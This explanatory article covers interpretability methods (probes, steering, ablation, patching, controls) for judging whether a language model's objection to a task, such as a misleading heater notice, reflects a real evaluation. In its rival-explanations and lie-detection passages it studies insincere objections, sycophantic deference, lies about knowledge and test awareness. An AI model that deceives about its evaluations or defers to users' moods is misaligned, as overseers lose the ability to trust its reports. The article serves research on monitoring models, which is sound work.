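# Judging an AI model's objection from its internal states

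## What is being judged, and how one looks inside a model

An objection is a language model's statement that it disagrees with a request or instruction. The model may also refuse the task, or it may object and then carry it out. The same words of objection can have different causes, and readers often cannot tell from the words alone which cause produced them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have developed tools that can help identify the cause.

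Suppose an employee of a heater manufacturer asks a model to write a notice to customers. The company's newest heater can overheat, but the employee wants the notice to offer a free replacement cord as routine service and not mention the danger. The employee also mentions that the assignment feels a bit off. The model declines, saying that the notice would mislead people, and adds, "I don't want to write this."

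That short reply contains a factual claim, an evaluation and a self-report. The factual claim is that customers who read the notice would form a false belief. The evaluation is that misleading customers about a danger is bad enough to justify declining. The self-report is that the model does not want to do the work. A model can make a similar factual claim without objecting to anything, as when one that sorts emails for a spam filter labels an email deceptive. An outsider can check the factual claim by comparing the notice with what the company knows about the heater, but no such check exists for the self-report. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document in which the company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, mentions that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what happens inside it.

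A model that tends to agree with users might object because the employee's remark made it seem that the user wanted an objection. The reply would then be a surface response, meaning an objection produced by cues in the prompt with no stable evaluation of the task behind it. Other explanations are possible, such as a habit of refusing anything that resembles fraud.

### Why the cause matters

Developers now invite their models to disagree. Askell and colleagues write that Claude can behave "like a conscientious objector" towards the people and companies whose instructions it normally follows. It may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or attempts to escape control. Anthropic has also committed to trying to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement with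 the company. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells GPT models in one new section to flag any disagreement they have with decisions.

A company that collects objections from an AI model has to decide which ones to act on. If it mistakes objections that only reflect users' moods for judgements about tasks, it may rewrite its guidelines for no good reason. It may also miss a warning about a harmful instruction, or about unintended values the model acquired in training, if it dismisses an objection that rests on a stable evaluation.

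The wording of the objection is weak evidence of what produced it, partly because Anthropic uses the constitution in training. One would expect a model trained on such a document to use fluent, principled language whatever the cause of its objection. The stated reasons may also be incomplete. A passage of the constitution quoted in the commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself, as long as it is open about not helping.

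### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which in large models runs to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer reads the vector at each token, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream:

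stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. At a given token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in a transformed mixture of information from their vectors. In the heater case, if the employee's remark about the assignment feeling off changed the model's answer, attention heads must have carried its influence from the tokens of the remark to the tokens where the model formed the answer, so an assessor can look for that influence in the attention heads.

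After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore writes an objection one token at a time, so the timing of a measurement matters. At the end of the prompt, before the reply begins, the numbers in the stream cannot depend on anything the model has written. A measurement taken two sentences into the reply may pick up little more than the fact that the text already contains "I don't want to".

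Researchers call these internal numbers activations.

### Directions and probes

Much of the work on activations starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the concept it represents.

The simplest way to find a candidate is the difference in means. One collects activations from two sets of prompts, averages each set and subtracts:

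r = μ₊ − μ₋

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) on prompts a model objects to and (1, 2) on prompts it carries out without objecting. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 4, gives the direction r = (1, 0). In this invented model, the first number is related to objecting, while the second has the same average in both sets.

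A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the products. For a yes-or-no property, it then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The difference in means can supply the weights directly, but logistic regression is more common. It searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

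Logistic regression and the difference in means can find different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which can help it classify examples. The difference in means avoids this tilt if the unrelated feature varies independently of truth in the data.

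Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two objections the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary replies the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The objection scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still make many mistakes if its user sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place.

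### Changing the activations

Probes only read. Other methods alter the activations while the model runs and then look for a change in its output.

Ablation removes a direction, or a whole component such as an attention head, from the computation. To ablate a direction r of length one from an activation x, one measures how far x extends along r and subtracts that amount:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the product x · r is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

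Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

Steering the same activation by α = 2 gives (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). A negative α shifts it the opposite way. Ablation sets the component along r to zero whatever its size, whereas steering shifts it by a fixed amount. If removing a direction makes the heater objection disappear, the direction played some part in producing it. If adding the direction creates an objection to a harmless task, that is weaker evidence of its role, because a strong enough push can put a model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce.

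In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, save the activations from the first run, and insert some of them into the second at a chosen token and layer. This does not require a direction. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the inserted activations carry some of what makes the two outputs differ. Patching transfers every difference between the runs at that location, including unwanted ones, so it works best when the prompts differ in a single respect.

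### Truth directions, an early case

In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the debate over their results raised most of the difficulties that anyone assessing a model's objection now faces. Critics soon found that some probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that the probes had learned something correlated with truth in their training data rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark tried to settle the question by testing LLaMA-2 models on simple, uncontroversial statements.

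Marks and Tegmark began with patching. The prompt contained two statements about cities, each labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one: "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A second version replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the city's name and probably encoded the city. The second was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the answer. The third was at the statement's last word and full stop, where the model had processed the whole claim but was not yet answering. The researchers thought this third group was the most likely to contain a representation of truth.

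Probes trained on these activations generalized surprisingly well. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching "smaller than" statements classified claims about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of statements seem to have little in common apart from truth.

The failures are at least as useful to an assessor. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models can represent features that correlate positively with truth on one set of statements and negatively on another. Their example is a feature for close association, since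 "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not a sentence contains "not". Training a probe on statements along with their opposites reduced the problem. They also tested whether the apparent truth direction might just represent how probable the text is, by training probes on nonfactual passages with likely or unlikely endings. On datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, those probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

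A probe for bad tasks could have the same problem. If researchers train it on requests to hide defects and on harmless requests, it might learn to detect words about hiding things, and then give a high score to a request to hide Easter eggs.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later showed one way a truth direction can arise. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. In such text, knowing whether the statements so far are true helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, at which point its predictions improved. The researchers also found support for this pattern in pretrained language models. Training to predict text can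 therefore be enough to produce a truth direction. The same may hold for a direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable tasks. Finding one would show that the model distinguishes the two, but not whether it uses that distinction to evaluate tasks when deciding what to do.

For the heater notice, truth directions bear only on the factual claim, and only loosely. "The notice would mislead people" is a prediction about readers, which is very different from a statement that a city is in a particular country. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, with the statements they used. They also exclude dishonest expressions of opinion from their study. These experiments do not test the evaluation or the self-report.

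### Readable information and used information

Activations hold a lot of information that has no bearing on a given reply. A probe may well be able to recover a prompt's language, length or politeness. If a probe can predict from the activations that the heater notice is deceptive, they contain that information, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the model used it in producing the objection.

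Marks and Tegmark measured the gap. They took directions from differently trained probes, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and checked whether the model now labelled the statements true. They also subtracted the directions from true statements. Their score compares the shift in the model's answers with the shift that would make the altered statements look exactly like genuine ones of the opposite kind. Write D for the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If D averages −0.8 on false statements and 0.8 on true ones, and adding the direction lifts the false statements to 0.4, the score is (0.4 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.75. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means a complete reversal. For the 13-billion-parameter model Marks and Tegmark report these scores:

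| Training data for the direction | Method | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Statements about cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, regardless of the method that produced them. But when the two directions drawn from city statements were used to change the model's answers, their effects differed by a factor of nearly five or six, which could not have been predicted from the probes' accuracy. The gap also depends on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the logistic-regression direction from city statements scored 0.55 and 0.99, close to the scores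 for the difference in means.

The last row of the table shows that a direction can change a model's output without representing what it is named for. That direction came from text that was neither true nor false, and the matching probe was poor at recognising truth in general, yet adding the direction changed the model's answers substantially. Marks and Tegmark give a likely reason, that true statements in the Spanish set were nearly always the more probable ones as well, but they list the result among their unanswered questions. Similarly, if adding an "objection direction" makes a model object, a researcher still has to rule out that the direction represents something other than objection.

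Disagreement between a probe and a model's words calls for similar care. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, small models by present standards, on three sets of factual questions. On one set, GPT-J's output probabilities gave the right answer 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, while a probe on its activations was right 71.0% of the time. On another set, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. Some earlier researchers had described such gaps as cases where a model knows the truth and says something else.

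Liu and colleagues found little support for that reading. The pattern it predicts, a confidently correct probe beside a confidently wrong answer, was rare on two of the three question sets. It was more common on the third, but so were errors by the probe. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the model was unsure, or because each did better on different questions. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. The probes also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe on two of the three sets.

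If the model objects to the heater notice while a probe for bad tasks returns a low score, the score alone is not enough to show that the objection is hollow. It may be low because the request is unlike those in the probe's training data. Liu and colleagues note that neither a probe's success nor its failure proves whether a model uses a feature. The model's evaluation of the task might be represented at a different token or layer, or in a form that no single direction captures.

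## Setting up the test: rival explanations, matched prompts and controls

Neither an objection's wording nor a probe score is enough to establish why the model objected. An assessor therefore lists the possible causes, predicts what they would observe under each, and looks for prompts on which those predictions differ.

Five explanations of the heater objection are worth testing. The model may have evaluated the task as bad, refused out of habit because the request resembles fraud, or deferred to the uneasy employee. It may have adopted a role, such as ethics adviser, in which people expect objections. Or it may be insincere, saying it does not want to write the notice while representing the task as acceptable.

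| Explanation | What it predicts in outputs | What it predicts in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the task | The objection follows the hidden danger, whatever the user seems to think | A state that separates the dangerous version from a harmless one before the reply begins, and that changes the objection when altered |
| Refusal habit | The model also objects to harmless requests that look like fraud | A strong refusal direction on both versions, with little else to separate them |
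| Deference to the user | The objection appears with the uneasy remark and fades without it | Attention heads carry the remark to the place where the answer forms, and blocking them removes the objection |
| Adopted role | The objection changes with the assigned character | Persona directions shift, and the state that tracks the task may shift with them |
| Insincere statement | The model objects, but picks the same task when offered a choice | The task looks acceptable internally, while a deception probe may score the statement highly |

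The explanations can all be true at once. A model may evaluate a task as bad and then decline through the same mechanism that produces all its refusals, and the default assistant is itself a character that the model plays. The practical question is how much of the objection depends on each.

Deference is the hardest rival explanation to separate from evaluation, because an employee who finds the assignment "a bit off" may know something that a careful reader would take into account. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when a model echoes a user's false claim but would otherwise have answered differently. An assessor can make the same comparison for objections by running the prompt without the employee's remark. If the objection disappears, the assessor can rerun the prompt with the unease attributed to an absent colleague. The remark should still have some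 effect if the model was treating it as evidence, but little if the model was deferring to the user.

An internal state that seems to explain the objection can itself have rival explanations. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews claims that language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. He argues that the same evidence would fit a preference, a judgement about value, a belief about someone else's feelings, or role-play. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same directions to represent the user's emotions as it does for its own character's. In the heater case, activity along a direction for unease might therefore represent the employee's unease. Williams also discusses an experiment in which models could end conversations and tended to end the kinds they said made them less happy. He points out that a learned judgement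 about which topics are inappropriate could produce both the reports and the exits.

### Testing the outputs first

A behavioural consistency test checks whether an objection persists across repeated samples, rewordings and contexts. It comes first because it takes little effort and needs only the model's outputs, not its activations. If the model objects to the heater notice in only two of twenty attempts, there may not be a stable objection to explain.

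Repeated samples matter because a model picks its words partly at random. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) scores the spread of a model's answers with a measure called Marginal Action Entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples in which the model takes action i. Suppose in ten attempts the model declines eight times, objects but writes the notice once, and writes it without comment once. Then H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.64. H is 0 if the model always takes the same action, and log 3, or about 1.10, if it splits evenly between three actions.

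Rewording the request is a weak test of why a model objects. If nearly every model answers both wordings the same way, a particular model's consistency reveals little about its reasons. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families judged ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios, with or without extended reasoning, though ten pairs are too few for precise rates.

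Developers can also train consistency without improving judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Gemma-4 model argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded the arguments that the model itself ranked highest. Reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But on everyday disputes, its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. It also accepted users' framing slightly more often and became worse at matching fables to their morals. Giving the original model four worked examples in its prompt, instead of training it, cut the order flips to 2.1% but raised its acceptance of users' framing from 5.2% to 29.0%.

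Consistency therefore counts against an explanation only if the test varied the cue that explanation depends on. Rewording the prompt doesn't rule out a refusal habit or a role that the model keeps throughout, since either can produce the same response to each version. Inconsistency isn't decisive either, because a model may evaluate the notice as bad and still write it sometimes when other considerations, such as being helpful, outweigh that evaluation.

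### Matched prompts for the heater notice

The assessor can learn more from the same outputs by changing one thing at a time, starting with the defect. In a matched version of the request, the heater is safe but its cord is slightly too short to reach some sockets, and the company again wants to offer a free replacement without saying why. Both requests involve a product fault, a free replacement and an omission, but only the original hides a danger. In another version, the danger remains but the notice discloses it. If the model objects to that as well, it is probably reacting to the mention of overheating.

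The employee's hint can be uneasy ("this feels a bit off"), neutral ("this came in today") or approving ("this seems fine to me"). These remarks should be about equally long and appear in the same place in the prompt. The assessor can leave the model as the default assistant or assign it a role, such as a copywriter loyal to the company or a consumer-safety officer. A safety officer has a professional duty to object, so it also helps to test an unrelated role, such as a travel writer, to see the effect of assigning any role.

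Running every combination shows whether the factors interact. The invented figures below give the percentage of samples in which three models object:

| Version of the request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, uneasy remark | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Danger, neutral remark | 85 | 15 | 10 |
| Short cord, uneasy remark | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Short cord, neutral remark | 5 | 10 | 5 |

For Model A, the danger adds 70 points when the remark is uneasy and 80 when it is neutral, an average of 75. The uneasy remark adds an average of only 10. Model B shows the opposite pattern, with averages of 5 for the danger and 65 for the remark, which points to deference. Model C's averages, 45 and 40, are misleading because it objects only when there is both a danger and an uneasy user. It may need the uneasy remark to detect the danger, or it may detect the danger without it but object only when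 the user seems receptive. Outputs alone can't distinguish these two explanations, but an internal measurement might, by showing whether the model distinguishes the dangerous request from the harmless one when the remark is neutral.

Even carefully matched statements can differ in an unwanted way. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", so a probe could succeed by detecting that word. To check for this, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell in models that had represented the difference between harmful and safe statements well, as one would expect if the meaning of the negation mattered. The researchers also wrote pairs that take contrasting positions on a topic without negating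 each other, and an assessor would want both kinds of pair.

Each version of the prompt needs more than one wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, crossed them to get 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around the same task text. He compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Using more tasks would therefore have made the estimate of each direction steadier without bringing it closer to the concept. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably on such a score would take about nine or ten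 pairs of framings, while researchers usually use one. That number may not hold for objections, but researchers should still write the danger, the remark and the role in many different ways and report the result for each.

### What would count as an evaluation

Suppose the objection varies with the danger, and the assessor finds an internal state that also varies with it. That state might represent the word "overheat", a risk of fire, the employee's discomfort or the badness of the task. Researchers have no agreed standard for telling when a state is an evaluation, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for counting a state as a belief. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

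Accuracy requires that a readout of the state be correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires consistent answers across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires that the model draw on the state as one draws on a belief when producing its output.

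Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Some early truth probes, trained only for accuracy, scored over 80% on common facts but 40–60% once the data included negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not represent it as both even and odd. However, many other properties are as coherent as truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, so coherence alone can't show that a probe tracks truth.

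Evaluations fit these requirements unevenly. Accuracy is the main problem, since there is no answer key for whether writing the heater notice is bad enough to decline. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, similarly finds no direct analogue of accuracy for emotion representations. She suggests that the nearest thing is appropriateness, or whether the state fits the situation. That is a normative question, and it is different from the one the assessor is asking. A model might evaluate concealing a fire risk as fine, which would be a bad evaluation but still the model's own.

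To test whether an objection is genuine, a better substitute for accuracy is agreement with the model's own choices. The assessor offers the model pairs of tasks, records which it picks, and checks whether the internal state predicts the picks. But the labels come from behaviour, so a state fitted to the model's choices will inherit any distortion in them. The prompts used to collect the choices must therefore not hint at the desired answer.

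The coherence requirement carries over in part. Rewording the heater request should not change how bad it is. It is less clear what should happen when requests are negated or combined. If a sentence is true, its negation is false, but writing the notice and refusing to write it might both be bad. Two tasks that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, such as listing elderly customers who live alone and drafting a frightening sales script. Consistent ranking is a more natural requirement. If the model represents task A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it should represent A as worse than C.

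Uniformity is optional in a sense, because a model could represent deceptive tasks as bad in one way and dangerous tasks as bad in another. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. Without uniformity, though, an assessor cannot trust the result of applying a probe trained on other tasks to the heater notice.

The use requirement transfers best from beliefs to evaluations, and may be even easier to test for evaluations. What a model does with a true belief depends on its goals, since both honesty and deception work better with true beliefs. An evaluation has a more predictable effect because, other things being equal, the model should choose a task less often the worse it seems. But not every effect on behaviour is enough. Zare notes that changing emotion representations alters a model's behaviour, but finds that this shows only a weak kind of use. Williams objects that a direction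 can make a model's text sound angrier without making the model seek or avoid anything. A direction that makes the heater reply more indignant but doesn't change which tasks the model chooses would fail this requirement.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for identifying evaluative representations. These represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than a descriptive property, as one might represent ice cream as good rather than as cold. On their account, an evaluative representation predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, changes when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and alters the model's choices when researchers steer along it. They apply these tests to a preference vector, a direction fitted to predict which tasks a model chooses. Their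 criteria concern choices between tasks, and a model may rank a task last because it is tedious. To identify an objection on principle, researchers also need to check that the state separates wrongful tasks from merely unattractive ones.

### Controls

A probe can appear to meet these requirements and still succeed for a trivial reason. The simplest safeguard is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words of the prompt without the model's activations. Noël ran one on a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers commonly use to find the refusal direction. Counts of individual words were enough to separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, and the length of the instruction alone gave 0.799. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on those instructions may therefore have detected only vocabulary. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses short strings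 of characters for its baseline, and Gilg and colleagues use a separate model that turns text into vectors, which is harder to beat. The model may still have an evaluation when the baseline is strong, since the badness of a task is usually visible in its text, but the assessor needs prompts whose wording does not predict the evaluation.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the procedure finds patterns where there are none. The researcher assigns the labels "objected" and "did not object" at random, retrains the probe and scores it against the true labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports such a test for probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. Their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. The highest value with shuffled labels was 0.622,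 so anyone who reports the best of many layers should compare it with the best layer from the shuffled runs. When Noël scrambled the labels behind one published set of directions and again took the best layer, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

A related control measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

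selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. Their accuracy on the real task was nearly the same, but more of the network's accuracy could have come from memory. This is one reason to start with linear probes when looking for an evaluation.

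Researchers can compare a direction they believe is meaningful with random directions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC near the chance level of 0.5 in all six models. But in *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 random directions on a dataset of lies and honest answers about hazardous knowledge, and the central 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.926. Most of the lies in that dataset were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not. The two groups probably differed in so many ways that an arbitrary direction could often tell them apart. An AUROC of 0.9 would therefore be unremarkable on that dataset, although it would be impressive for separating the test prompts from the ordinary ones.

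In steering experiments, the random direction must also have the same size as the real one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that three random directions left refusals unchanged at moderate strength. When the added vector was larger than the activations themselves, one of the three removed many of the refusals. An assessor who removes the heater objection by steering that strongly may simply have disrupted the model.

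A stricter control compares replies that have identical wording but different underlying states. In the dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore also scored the detectors on only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 of these the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and in 112 it was being honest. A detector can't use the wording to tell these replies apart, and several of the detectors did much worse on them. To build one of their directions, they also wrote the same denial into the model's reply after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer.

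The heater version would place the same two sentences of objection after the dangerous request and after the harmless one, and compare the activations. This removes differences in the reply but not in the request. In the study of lies, a text classifier could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers matched the questions more closely. When testing for lies, researchers can also establish that a model knows an answer by asking for it, but they have no comparable way to establish that a model objecting to a task really evaluates it as bad. The closest available check is which tasks the model chooses when given no hints.

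Testing a probe on topics left out of its training shows whether it has learned about evaluation or about a subject. Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. For the heater notice, the training tasks should include no product defects. They might concern medical advice, school essays and personal finance, with bad and acceptable tasks in each. Probes can perform much worse outside their training data. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset of lies averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others.

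Even with all these controls, the researcher still has many choices, including the wording, the layer, the token and the size of the steering push. Across Noël's 36 pairs of framings, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, so a researcher could have reported a trend in either direction by choosing the prompt that showed it. The remedy is to fix the criteria in advance and report the failures. Al Zami and colleagues set six tests before scoring one of their detectors against randomly chosen roles, and reported that the detector failed two of the tests. They also disclosed that they had chosen two layers after seeing the results.

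Before collecting any activations, an assessor of the heater objection would write down the prompts, the layer, the token and the result that would count against each explanation. For example, the assessor might decide to reject the evaluation account if the candidate state responds more to the employee's remark than to the danger, or if steering along it changes the objection no more than a push of the same size in a random direction.

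## Testing whether the model evaluates the task as bad

The evaluation account predicts that the model has an internal state representing the heater notice as a bad task before the reply begins. Once the prompts and criteria are written down, the assessor can look for that state. The closest published candidate is the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues, which predicts the tasks a model picks when it has to choose. Choosing between tasks is different from objecting to one, so the vector can provide only part of the answer.

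### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma-3-27B and repeated some experiments on Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it pick one. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, the prompt required the model to name its choice and then complete that task. About three quarters of the tasks were ordinary user requests, short instructions and competition math problems. The rest were harmful requests and requests that put a model's values in conflict.

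The researchers then turned the choices into scores called utilities, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had done in *Utility Engineering* (2025) for choices between states of the world. In their model, the utility of a task varies a little from one comparison to the next, around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model picks task A over task B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

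Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It equals 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows. Suppose the harmless short-cord notice has a mean of 0.8, the notice that hides the danger has a mean of −1.0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1.8 / 1) ≈ 0.96, so the model picks the harmless notice 96% of the time. If each variance were 1.62, the result would be Φ(1.8 / 1.8) ≈ 0.84. Fitting works backward, with a computer searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices.

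Only differences between utilities affect the choices, so adding 10 to every task's mean utility would not change them. A negative utility therefore does not show that the model evaluates a task as bad. The model is also not offered the option of rejecting both tasks. In the earlier report's test of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model refused about 35% of the harmful requests, which probably distorted the fit. The utilities may therefore be least reliable for the tasks a model is most likely to object to.

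In other respects the choices are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. In the earlier report, utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

To find the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues showed the model one task at a time and saved the activations at the end of the user's turn. They trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from these activations and used the probe's weights as the vector. An assessor can score the heater notice the same way, from a single request, before the model writes anything.

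### Prediction and tracking

On tasks left out of training, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A correlation this high still allows many individual errors. In the earlier report, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted with 77% accuracy which of two tasks Gemma would choose.

Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only detected mathematics would predict many of its choices. The probe did better than the text-only baseline, which was a second probe trained on a text encoder's vectors. Its lead grew when the test tasks came from topics absent from training. In the earlier report, which used a weaker encoder, the correlations on new topics were 0.82 for Gemma's activations and 0.35 for the encoder's vectors. But activations from the pretrained Gemma,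 before its training as an assistant, also predicted the assistant's choices, with a correlation of 0.63. The probe may therefore rely partly on information that describes tasks without evaluating them.

An evaluation of a task should change when the model takes on a different character, while a description of the task should not. Gilg and colleagues compared scores for about 500 harmful requests with scores for harmless rewrites of them. For Gemma's default assistant, the harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower on average. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona that enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 points higher on average. The gap in the text encoder's scores did not change sign.

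That reversal occurred only on Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading at the end of a reply they had written for the model. At the end of the user's turn, the evil persona shrank the gap on both models but did not reverse it. The text encoder also separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at that position. So the evidence that the vector represents evaluation is weaker at the end of the user's turn, which is the most useful place to read it.

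### Steering the choices

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations at the words of task A and subtracted it at the words of task B. At layer 23, changes of at most 6% of the activations' average size moved the probability of choosing A from about 0.01 to 0.99 across 150 task pairs. They extended the range to 6% after seeing the results, so the end points are exploratory. In the earlier report, steering along random directions had almost no average effect on choices.

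Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, while the probes predicted utilities best between layers 26 and 35. An assessor who steered only where the probe was most accurate might wrongly conclude that the vector had no influence. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, steering did not have an effect like Gemma's at any tested layer. At the layer where the Qwen probe was most accurate, steering moved the probability of choosing a task by about 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma.

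Removing the vector from Gemma left its choice unchanged on 98–99% of pairs, compared with 75–97% when a random direction was removed. Gilg and colleagues think the model probably spreads the computation over many directions, though removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter. Although the vector can determine a choice, Gemma can make the same choice without it, so an objection that persists after the vector is removed could still depend on an evaluation.

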